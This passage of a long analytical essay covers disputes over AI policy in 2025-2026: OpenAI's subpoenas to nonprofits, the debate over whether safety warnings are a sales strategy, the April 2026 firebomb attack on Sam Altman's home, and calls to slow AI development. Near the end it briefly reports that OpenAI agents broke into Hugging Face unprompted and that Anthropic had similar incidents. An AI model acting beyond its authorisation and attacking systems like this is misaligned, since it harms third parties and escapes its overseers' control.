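OpenAI had reason to worry about Musk. He had sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its original purpose for commercial gain, and in February 2025 he had offered to buy it for $97.4 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that a court filing in August showed he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid. OpenAI had also filed its own claims, accusing Musk of harassment.

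Meanwhile, several nonprofits were campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI began sending them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. By 20 October, at least seven groups had received one, including FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and The Midas Project, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Encode had worked on SB 53. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed.

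Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 in 2024 and was now Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode received one as well. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, is scathing about OpenAI but reproduces the nine requests in full, after OpenAI's Jason Kwon released them:

| What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk, Meta, FLI or a bid for OpenAI? |
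|---|---|
| Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination or messages with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI about OpenAI or the lawsuit (two requests) | Yes |
| Records of donations from Musk | Yes |
| Records of Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Records about offers to buy OpenAI | Yes |
| The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
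| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |

The first six of these nine requests have a plausible connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI also had some reason to suspect FLI, since the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021. The last three are much harder to justify. For example, the request about SB 53 would have covered a message from a former OpenAI employee to Encode about whistleblower protection, even if neither had ever dealt with Musk.

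### OpenAI's explanation and the recipients' answers

Kwon said Encode had quickly filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, which he found odd for a safety organisation. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called the subpoena routine, said he understood that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and argued that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents first and then negotiate. According to The Decoder, he also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards.

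Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. He said one might have called OpenAI's request good faith if it had only asked about Musk. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, would have been happy to answer a question about Musk too, but OpenAI asked him for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, which Johnston suggested made it unlikely that Musk was funding it.

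Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that the subpoenas were routine. Encode was not a party to the lawsuit but had filed an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider advises the court. Page thought it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one, and three of the other groups had not done so. All the groups had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of them on an open letter against OpenAI's plans.

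Page and Kwon also disagreed about Encode's funding, which Page said the brief already contained information about. They could both be right, since stating who paid for a brief reveals less than naming every donor. But Page's argument about the other groups is difficult to answer. Kwon's reason for subpoenaing them was that they, like Musk, had opposed the restructuring. Many people could oppose it without Musk's help, for instance because they thought a charity should keep control of OpenAI's assets. The San Francisco Foundation, which held that view, had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

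Kwon's claim that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 is literally defensible but incomplete. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key parts of the law. Asking for an amendment is different from asking for a veto, but an amendment is more than a technical comment if it excuses a company from most of a law's duties.

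It is less certain that OpenAI set out to intimidate anyone. The timing supports Calvin's accusation, since the subpoenas arrived while legislators were still debating SB 53 and officials were still considering the restructuring. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years and could not remember a company behaving like this, suggested that OpenAI may instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon made that explanation less likely when he defended the requests instead of withdrawing the broad ones. Calvin also listed former clients of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, including the film producer Harvey Weinstein's company. This was guilt by association and much weaker evidence than the requests themselves.

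The subpoenas' effect on the nonprofits is clearer than OpenAI's intent. A group can ignore a post on X that accuses it of working for Musk, but it needs lawyers to respond to a subpoena based on the same suspicion. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal costs.

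### Dissent at OpenAI and what the courts did

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was trying to harm the company, but he thought there was plenty of public material to use against Musk and many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He thought OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but criticised "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

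The courts had already become impatient with OpenAI's requests for evidence, though mainly those about Musk himself. In August a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company wanted. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of that month a magistrate judge had blocked further requests about the bid and any part Meta played in it, ruling that they would have to wait. The ruling did not decide whether the nonprofits had to comply. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

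Neither side's main goal seems to have depended on the subpoenas. Newsom had signed SB 53, and at the end of October the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead with conditions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Kwon asked the same attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". OpenAI then won the trial against him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but the win did not show that Encode or The Midas Project had been working for Musk.

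### Three versions of the charge that safety is a business strategy

Sacks's accusation has outlived his quarrel with Clark. When developers called for a slower pace of AI development in the autumn of 2026, commentators again suspected a business strategy. The suspicion comes in three versions, and each implies something that people could check:

| Version | How the company gains | What one would expect to see |
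|---|---|---|
| Hype | Danger advertises power, which attracts investors and customers | Companies warn most when they are raising money, and people with nothing to sell worry less |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms | Concern about present harms falls, or legislators do less about them |
| Capture | Regulation keeps out smaller rivals | Large developers back rules that reach small companies, and resist exemptions for them |

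The hype and capture versions of the accusation are hard to reconcile. Hype works best if nobody acts on the warning, because a government that believed it might ban the product, while capture works only if a government does act. A company could try for a little of both, but a critic who switches freely between them can explain anything the company does. If it supports a law, the critic can say it wants to capture the regulator, and if it opposes the law, the critic can say it never meant the warning. A fair critic has to choose one version and accept what it predicts about the company's behavior.

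The distraction version has had the most direct test, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction make readers less concerned about immediate harms. The capture version also fits poorly with California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which both exempted small developers from their main duties. A company hoping to crush start-ups should have disliked those exemptions. OpenAI, Google and Meta did oppose SB 1047, but a simpler explanation is that the bill would have cost them money. The capture version fits better with the federal licence that Altman proposed in 2023, which could have kept out newcomers.

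### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes existential risk from AI seriously, calls all three versions "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that independent experts are just as worried as company employees, that company leaders held their views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

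Alexander's main evidence about experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. The median estimate of that risk was therefore at least 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey. That doesn't prove that researchers became more worried, because the earlier question had a hundred-year limit and the wording Alexander quotes has none.

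According to Alexander, most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear, but it does not quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", which would require comparing company researchers' answers with everyone else's. If a fifth of the respondents worked for AI companies and all of them gave at least 10 per cent, more than 37 per cent of the others would still have had to do the same for the total to pass half. So many people without AI products to sell would be worried even on assumptions that favour the sceptics. The sceptics could still say that academics picked up the fear from companies, or that company staff exaggerate it.

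Alexander also lists individuals. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent, and Bengio has turned to activism. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though that could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and said that developers were "gambling with our lives". These are good reasons to believe that each of them is sincere, but a poor guide to how common such views are, since the news doesn't cover researchers who leave because the work seems safe enough for others to finish. Alexander is also careless about Hinton, whom he describes as unaffiliated with a major AI company just after mentioning his job at Google.

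The early record is most useful for judging Amodei's motives. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside the technology industry, he discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation that runs to 62 published pages. He is very unlikely to have been preparing to market Anthropic then. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. Altman similarly called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

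The record shows that Amodei did not make up his concern to sell Claude. But a long-held belief can later become profitable, and the record cannot show why he repeats his concern at a particular moment or prefers one rule to another. Evidence that a belief came before the financial interest should also protect people who reach the opposite conclusion. Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction long before he had that company, so the remark gives readers the same reason to doubt him that Alexander rejects in Amodei's case.

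The claim that a plot would be foolish is plausible, at least for the crudest kind of plot. An executive who says his product might kill everyone gives legislators a reason to restrict it and lawyers something to quote later in court. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, and a milder version of this one is not foolish. A business customer choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one known for worrying about safety, in which case that supplier profits from its caution whether or not anyone planned it.

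### How a sincere warning can also sell

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, had made roughly this point six days before Alexander's article, in response to Coxon's insistence that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the risks could be real and the warnings could sell the product anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and to justify such prices they needed investors to believe in an extraordinarily powerful technology. The warnings could help, he suggested, because an AI able to end civilisation could surely also do routine work such as answering emails.

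Most of Alexander's evidence does not address this argument, because Serazio writes that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Evidence that Amodei was sincere in 2013 cannot refute a claim about the effect of his words in 2026. Serazio's version is also fairer than Sacks's, because a person can accept it without calling anyone a liar.

It does need evidence, though, that investors would pay more, or customers buy more, after hearing about extinction than after hearing only about useful products. Anthis and colleagues argued that warnings about superintelligence can excite investors. But Serazio's own research on advertising is partly at odds with such an effect. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses, which companies apparently prefer to danger when they advertise to the public. He also notes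 that AI is deeply unpopular in America, and a warning of extinction seems unlikely to make it better liked. The warnings may impress investors but frighten customers, and comparing how each group responds to the same statement would help to settle the question.

An AI executive can be both a believer and a profiteer, which Andreessen's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers obscures by putting the two in separate groups. A manufacturer of smoke alarms can similarly be honest about the danger of fire and earn more when people listen, although AI developers, unlike the manufacturer, also help create the danger they warn about. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely than others to found AI companies, and also more likely to fear what they are building. They may then persuade themselves that the safest policy is the one that suits their company.

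### Evidence that would separate conviction from self-interest

The most informative evidence about a company's motives would be its support for a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals. Suppose a law requires safety tests that Anthropic already carries out, so that complying costs Anthropic $1 million and a competitor $20 million. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support that law even if it thought the tests were useless. If complying instead cost Anthropic $20 million and the competitor $1 million, Anthropic's support would be much harder to explain as strategy.

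Anthropic's record so far is mixed. Backing SB 53 and asking for fewer lawsuits under SB 1047 both suited it commercially. Stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei has urged, hurt Chinese rivals and American chip sellers more than Anthropic. Anthropic may have been right on all three questions, but none of these positions required much commercial sacrifice. Defying the White House was probably a bigger sacrifice. Nolan reported that Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the government had recently approved its Claude app, but few businesses would choose a public quarrel with the president's AI adviser. Even so, the quarrel could help Anthropic, for example by attracting employees who disliked the administration.

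Executives may reveal more in private, where they have no public to impress. Alexander cites a *New Yorker* report about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win. If his memory is accurate, concern about a race and commercial pressure were both real inside OpenAI but belonged largely to different people, so a single judgment of "OpenAI's motives" would be wrong about at least some of them.

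Lawsuits sometimes reveal such material. In May 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give testimony from the Musk trial to its opponents in separate copyright cases. According to Bloomberg Law, the testimony of Altman, Brockman and others might show that OpenAI had described the commercial nature of its work inconsistently. Critics could similarly check whether an executive describes the dangers of AI in the same terms to senators, investors and colleagues.

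These checks apply equally to people who oppose regulation. An investor who says state laws would destroy start-ups has a financial reason to say so, just as Anthropic may have one to disagree. He would be more convincing if he also opposed a rule that hurt his competitors' start-ups but spared his own.

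## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the call to lower the temperature, April 2026

In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The attack shifted the argument from why people warn of AI's dangers to whether such warnings get people hurt. Altman asked for calmer language and "good-faith criticism and debate". Some commentators blamed safety advocates for the attack, while others pointed out that Altman himself had been talking about extinction since 2015.

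### The attack and the criminal case

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the FBI's sworn account. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Neither incident caused injuries.

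Police also found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document in three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer claimed to have "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example", and he listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". In the third, a letter to Altman, he wrote that if Altman survived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college that day.

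Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. Federal prosecutors accuse him of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and of possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (El Nuevo Día, *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, 2026), and carry 19 years to life.

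He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had acted out of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and the judge ordered an evaluation. Ward had earlier called the case a property crime at best and accused prosecutors of courting a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the attack was targeted and she would have charged it the same way whoever the victim was. The document, if he wrote it, is hard to reconcile with Ward's claim that he wished nobody harm, though a mental illness could still affect the verdict or sentence. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that on 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors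 must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

Commentators often mention two shootings together with the firebomb. The first happened a few days earlier in Indianapolis, where somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". The second happened near Altman's house on 12 April. Police arrested two people, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026), but OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated to the firebomb. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, still counted it as a second attack on the home. So did Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, which blamed the safety movement for both. Counting the second shooting as anti-AI violence requires evidence of motive, which the arrests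 don't provide.

### What Altman wrote

Altman published a blog post that Friday afternoon with a photograph of his husband and their young son, which he hoped would deter the next attacker. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduced much of the post. He wrote that working towards prosperity for everyone was a moral obligation and that the world deserved "huge amounts of AI". He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", because society was going through its largest change in a long time, and perhaps ever. Fortune (2026) reported that he still expected technological progress to make the future "unbelievably good".

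As in his essays, Altman did not want AI to leave power in a few hands, and he wrote that the democratic process had to remain "more powerful than companies". He compared the struggle among AI companies to Tolkien's "Ring of Power", which corrupts whoever wants it, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. In a passage that The Verge quoted at length, he wrote that much criticism of the industry came from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes", which he called "quite valid". He said people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while the debate went on.

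A safety advocate could recognise their own view in that description, so Altman does well on the accuracy test. He was less fair to the journalists who had just written about him. Days before the attack, the *New Yorker* had published a 16,000-word profile of Altman and asked in the headline whether he could be trusted. Altman, who had taken part in the profile, called it "incendiary" in his post. He wrote that he had brushed aside someone's warning that the article made things more dangerous for him, and that he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

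Altman did not quite say that the profile had caused the attack, though The Decoder read him that way. But in a post about a firebomb, calling it "incendiary" linked the reporting to the crime without showing that any of it was wrong. Altman was asking the public to trust his company with a technology he considers extremely powerful, so reporting on his honesty is relevant to whether it should. He was more open about his record elsewhere in the post, admitting that he had handled a conflict with OpenAI's previous board badly and apologising to people he had hurt.

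### Who raised the temperature?

Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked what de-escalation could mean when the loudest warnings had come from the companies. Musk had said in 2014 that developers were "summoning the demon". Altman had compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as saying that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". In January 2026 Amodei had written that "Humanity needs to wake up". Newton thought the executives had been honest and that the public had begun to believe them. If the danger is that great, he asked, shouldn't people be expected to "(non-violently) freak out"?

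Newton called the violence terrifying and wrong, and said that Altman's warnings in no way meant he deserved it. His complaint that OpenAI fights the democratic oversight it recommends bears on Altman's sincerity, but it doesn't show that calmer language would be a mistake, and neither do Altman's own past warnings. Newton's question about what Altman's call meant is harder to answer. Altman described both the fear and much of the criticism as valid, so it is unclear what he wanted people to stop saying.

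Not everyone at OpenAI spoke in the spirit of Altman's post. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, connected the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers", and said that putting such ideas out "does" have consequences. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports this in slightly different words. Safety advocates would not recognise this as their view, because their dark view is of uncontrolled AI, and most of them want to slow it down for humanity's sake. Altman had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so if the idea has consequences, he shares the responsibility. In the same days, Newton reported a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer said that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the belief that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the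 company's leaders should stop caricaturing their competitor.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, went further than Lehane and called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's online posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process". Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in a headline, a label people also use for Hinton and Bengio.

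Wright separated the question of who is responsible for violence from the question of what speech makes it more likely, which Lehane and Krishnan had treated as one. He argued that speakers are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, and that making them legally responsible would threaten democracy. But he thought it legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, since the answer can help conscientious people choose their words. He suggested, while admitting he was speculating, that another cause was people's despair when rich investors and executives keep AI regulation off the agenda. He saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than that despair. Wright also used heated language himself, calling Yudkowsky "Doomer-in-chief" and likening a popular technology podcast to a Soviet newspaper.

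### The safety groups' replies

Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, also condemned it and denied that the suspect had ever been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Musk, who was about to face Altman in court, said he agreed with a post that called the violence unacceptable.

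PauseAI had the most to explain, because the suspect had used its public forum on Discord. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gave details that outsiders could check. The suspect had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role, attended no events and received no support. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had started deleting his messages after the attack and stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

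The suspect's posts show how hard a moderator's job is. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and once wrote that "it's time to actually act", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. Thousands of people write such things and mean only that they will attend a march. Dorf on Law's *What's Wrong With Political Violence?* (2022), written after an armed man set out to kill a Supreme Court justice, argued that nobody can control everyone who sympathises with a cause.

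PauseAI added that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Newton and Wright made similar claims about access to politics. The idea is plausible, but it would also justify PauseAI's existence, so it needs independent evidence. This case is a poor example because the suspect had found a peaceful movement and, according to his lawyer, publicly advocated peaceful measures, yet police arrested him outside OpenAI with a jug of kerosene. One person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said it would be wrong to blame safety advocates, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a reason for extreme action, so the movement has to make preventing radicalisation "an active, ongoing effort".

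### Do warnings cause attacks?

By the end of April, people had blamed at least four things for the firebomb, and each explanation has something in its favour:

| Suggested cause | Who suggested it | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *New Yorker* profile | Altman, tentatively | It appeared days before the attack | The suspect had joined PauseAI's forum two years before |
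| Warnings of extinction | Lehane, Krishnan, Weiss-Blatt | He allegedly wrote about "our impending extinction" | Millions have heard the warnings and almost none have attacked anyone |
| Rich people blocking regulation | Wright | He allegedly listed investors as well as executives | No passage that the authorities quoted mentions lobbying |
| Mental illness | His lawyer and parents | A judge thought an evaluation worthwhile | It would not explain why he chose Altman |

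These causes can also work together. A person in crisis might have become violent anyway, with the ideas around him determining only whom he attacked. In that case, extinction warnings would have put AI executives in more danger without increasing total violence. Or the warnings might have made a harmless person dangerous. It is impossible to tell from one case which of these happened.

In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with either mild metaphors of violence, such as "fighting" for a cause, or neutral wording. The metaphors increased support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. That fits the worry that heated language affects a few listeners much more than the average one. But agreeing with a statement in a survey is very far from making a firebomb, and Kalmoe tested metaphors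 of combat rather than predictions of catastrophe.

Studies of attackers are more relevant to this case. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in 2014 and found that about a third had a history of mental illness. In nearly two-thirds of cases, friends or family knew beforehand that the person intended violence. These findings suggest that the people around a potential attacker are better placed to stop him than a writer he has never met. They don't show how often a writer's words contributed.

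The small number of attackers makes it harder to tell whether warnings about AI lead to violence. Suppose ten million people have heard that AI may cause extinction, and the warning moves one in a million of them to violence. The ten resulting attacks would do serious harm, but no survey could detect an effect that small, and nobody could identify the ten people in advance. The warnings may therefore be dangerous even though nearly all listeners are peaceful. One attacker quoted them, but that doesn't show that they caused the attack.

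Violence against new technology also doesn't depend on fear of extinction. The Indianapolis gunman left a note about data centres. The experts Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted compared the attacks to those of the Industrial Revolution, when English textile workers broke machines that threatened their livelihoods and, in 1812, some murdered a mill owner. Even if safety advocates said nothing, people who feared for their jobs or neighbourhoods would still have reasons to be angry.

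### A warning, a dehumanising attack and incitement

"Rhetoric" covers several kinds of speech, and a sensible rule for one of them would be a bad rule for another.

A warning describes a danger and usually asks for a remedy. "Superintelligence could kill everyone, so governments should ban it" is frightening, but it asks listeners to support a law. Susan Benesch, who studies speech that precedes mass violence, would still advise some caution. She pays particular attention to claims that another group threatens the audience's survival, because they can make violence look like self-defence. A warning about AI names a technology as the threat, but it comes closer to her category when the speaker adds that five named men are about to kill the audience's children.

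A dehumanising attack, such as calling people vermin, denies that an opponent deserves ordinary moral concern and adds no evidence to the argument. Yet dehumanisation may explain less about this case than one would expect. In experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanising victims made people readier to harm them for gain, but not readier to harm them as a deserved punishment. People who want to punish someone have to believe he could have chosen better. The letter urging Altman to redeem himself is consistent with a wish to punish. If that was the motive, speakers should be careful with moral condemnation of individuals as well as with insults.

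Incitement means urging people to commit a crime. Under the US Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. As the authorities describe it, the suspect's document encouraged others to kill and listed addresses, so it at least advocated murder. The CAIS statement, the *New Yorker* profile and Yudkowsky's book do not advocate murder. Critics may think the book is wrong or reckless, but Krishnan, in using the phrase "logical outcome", treats it as if it had recommended the attack.

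### Speaking honestly about a danger without inviting violence

Someone who believes that AI may well kill everyone can't honestly call the danger small, so asking them to "de-escalate" by sounding less worried is asking them to lie. But they can still reject violence and explain why it would fail.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, tried to do this three days after the attack. He began by arguing that a well-run state uses force predictably, so people can avoid it by obeying the law, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. He wants a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with military action as a last resort against a country that defied it. He complained that opponents shorten this to "bombing datacenters", which leaves out the treaty, the diplomacy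 and the governments.

He then argued that individual violence couldn't achieve the treaty's purpose. If Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its researchers would move elsewhere and its rivals would buy its chips. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so ending 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the victims. The attack would also frighten the politicians and voters whose support a treaty needs.

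This is a reply to Krishnan. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone supports firebombing only if firebombing would prevent superintelligence. This argument also works on the people who most need to hear it, those who accept the danger and have stopped caring about ordinary morality.

Yudkowsky supported the argument by claiming that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But those campaigns sought to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, not to regulate an industry. Experiments on public sympathy are closer to the AI case. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues found that reading about nonviolent protest improved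 people's opinion of a cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the effect of violent protest was close to zero (−0.04, with a likely range from −0.19 to 0.12). Violence therefore seems to lose the benefit of peaceful protest, but these experiments don't establish that it backfires.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers found a larger gap in his argument. He had compared violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, and one commenter replied that an attacker would not see it that way. An attacker may think that Altman is driving the race and that removing or frightening him would slow it down. Yudkowsky concedes that closing down some research would give humanity "slightly more time", and FLI had thought even a six-month pause worth asking for. Unlike an assassination, a coordinated pause binds competitors and gives people a chance to use the time. But if the argument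 against violence rests only on results, someone who expects different results can use the same reasoning to justify it.

The practical argument against violence therefore needs a moral one beside it, that trying to kill Altman would be wrong even if it delayed superintelligence by a year. Yudkowsky made a version of this moral argument in a 2008 essay, where he wrote that people who conclude that harming others serves the greater good should distrust the conclusion, because human minds reach it too easily. In 2026 he gave morality little space, saying that some readers would find it unconvincing. That was probably a mistake, since critics could read him as opposing violence only for practical reasons.

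He was fairer to accelerationists as a group than some of them were to him. After showing posts that taunted safety advocates for not being violent, he noted that another accelerationist had objected, and he called the offenders "bad apples and not a bad barrel". But he also guessed at what "some part of their brain" wanted and called some of them sociopaths. He said the taunts were dangerous because of what they might lead an unstable reader to do, and he could have made that point without speculating about the offenders' psychology.

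A speaker who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent can keep saying so, while also saying which law he wants, criticising a company's decisions without calling its head a monster, and leaving out home addresses. This would not stop every attacker, but it would not make the warning any less accurate. Altman could apply the same standard to his own request. He could keep saying that fear of AI is justified, and name the kinds of statement he wants people to drop, beginning with any he has made himself.

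## The calls to slow AI in autumn 2026 and the dispute over human control

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. Events that summer had made this easier to say. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed slower progress in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The argument that followed was about both the danger and the people warning of it. By November it had become a quarrel over whether Anthropic wanted AI to run society.

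### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reported that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that people building AI genuinely believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". His post soon had more than 125 million views.

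Coxon was describing what his colleagues believed, and at least one of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote that month that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But this belief may be mistaken even if it is sincere, and "people building AI" covers thousands of researchers, many of whom think the risk is small.

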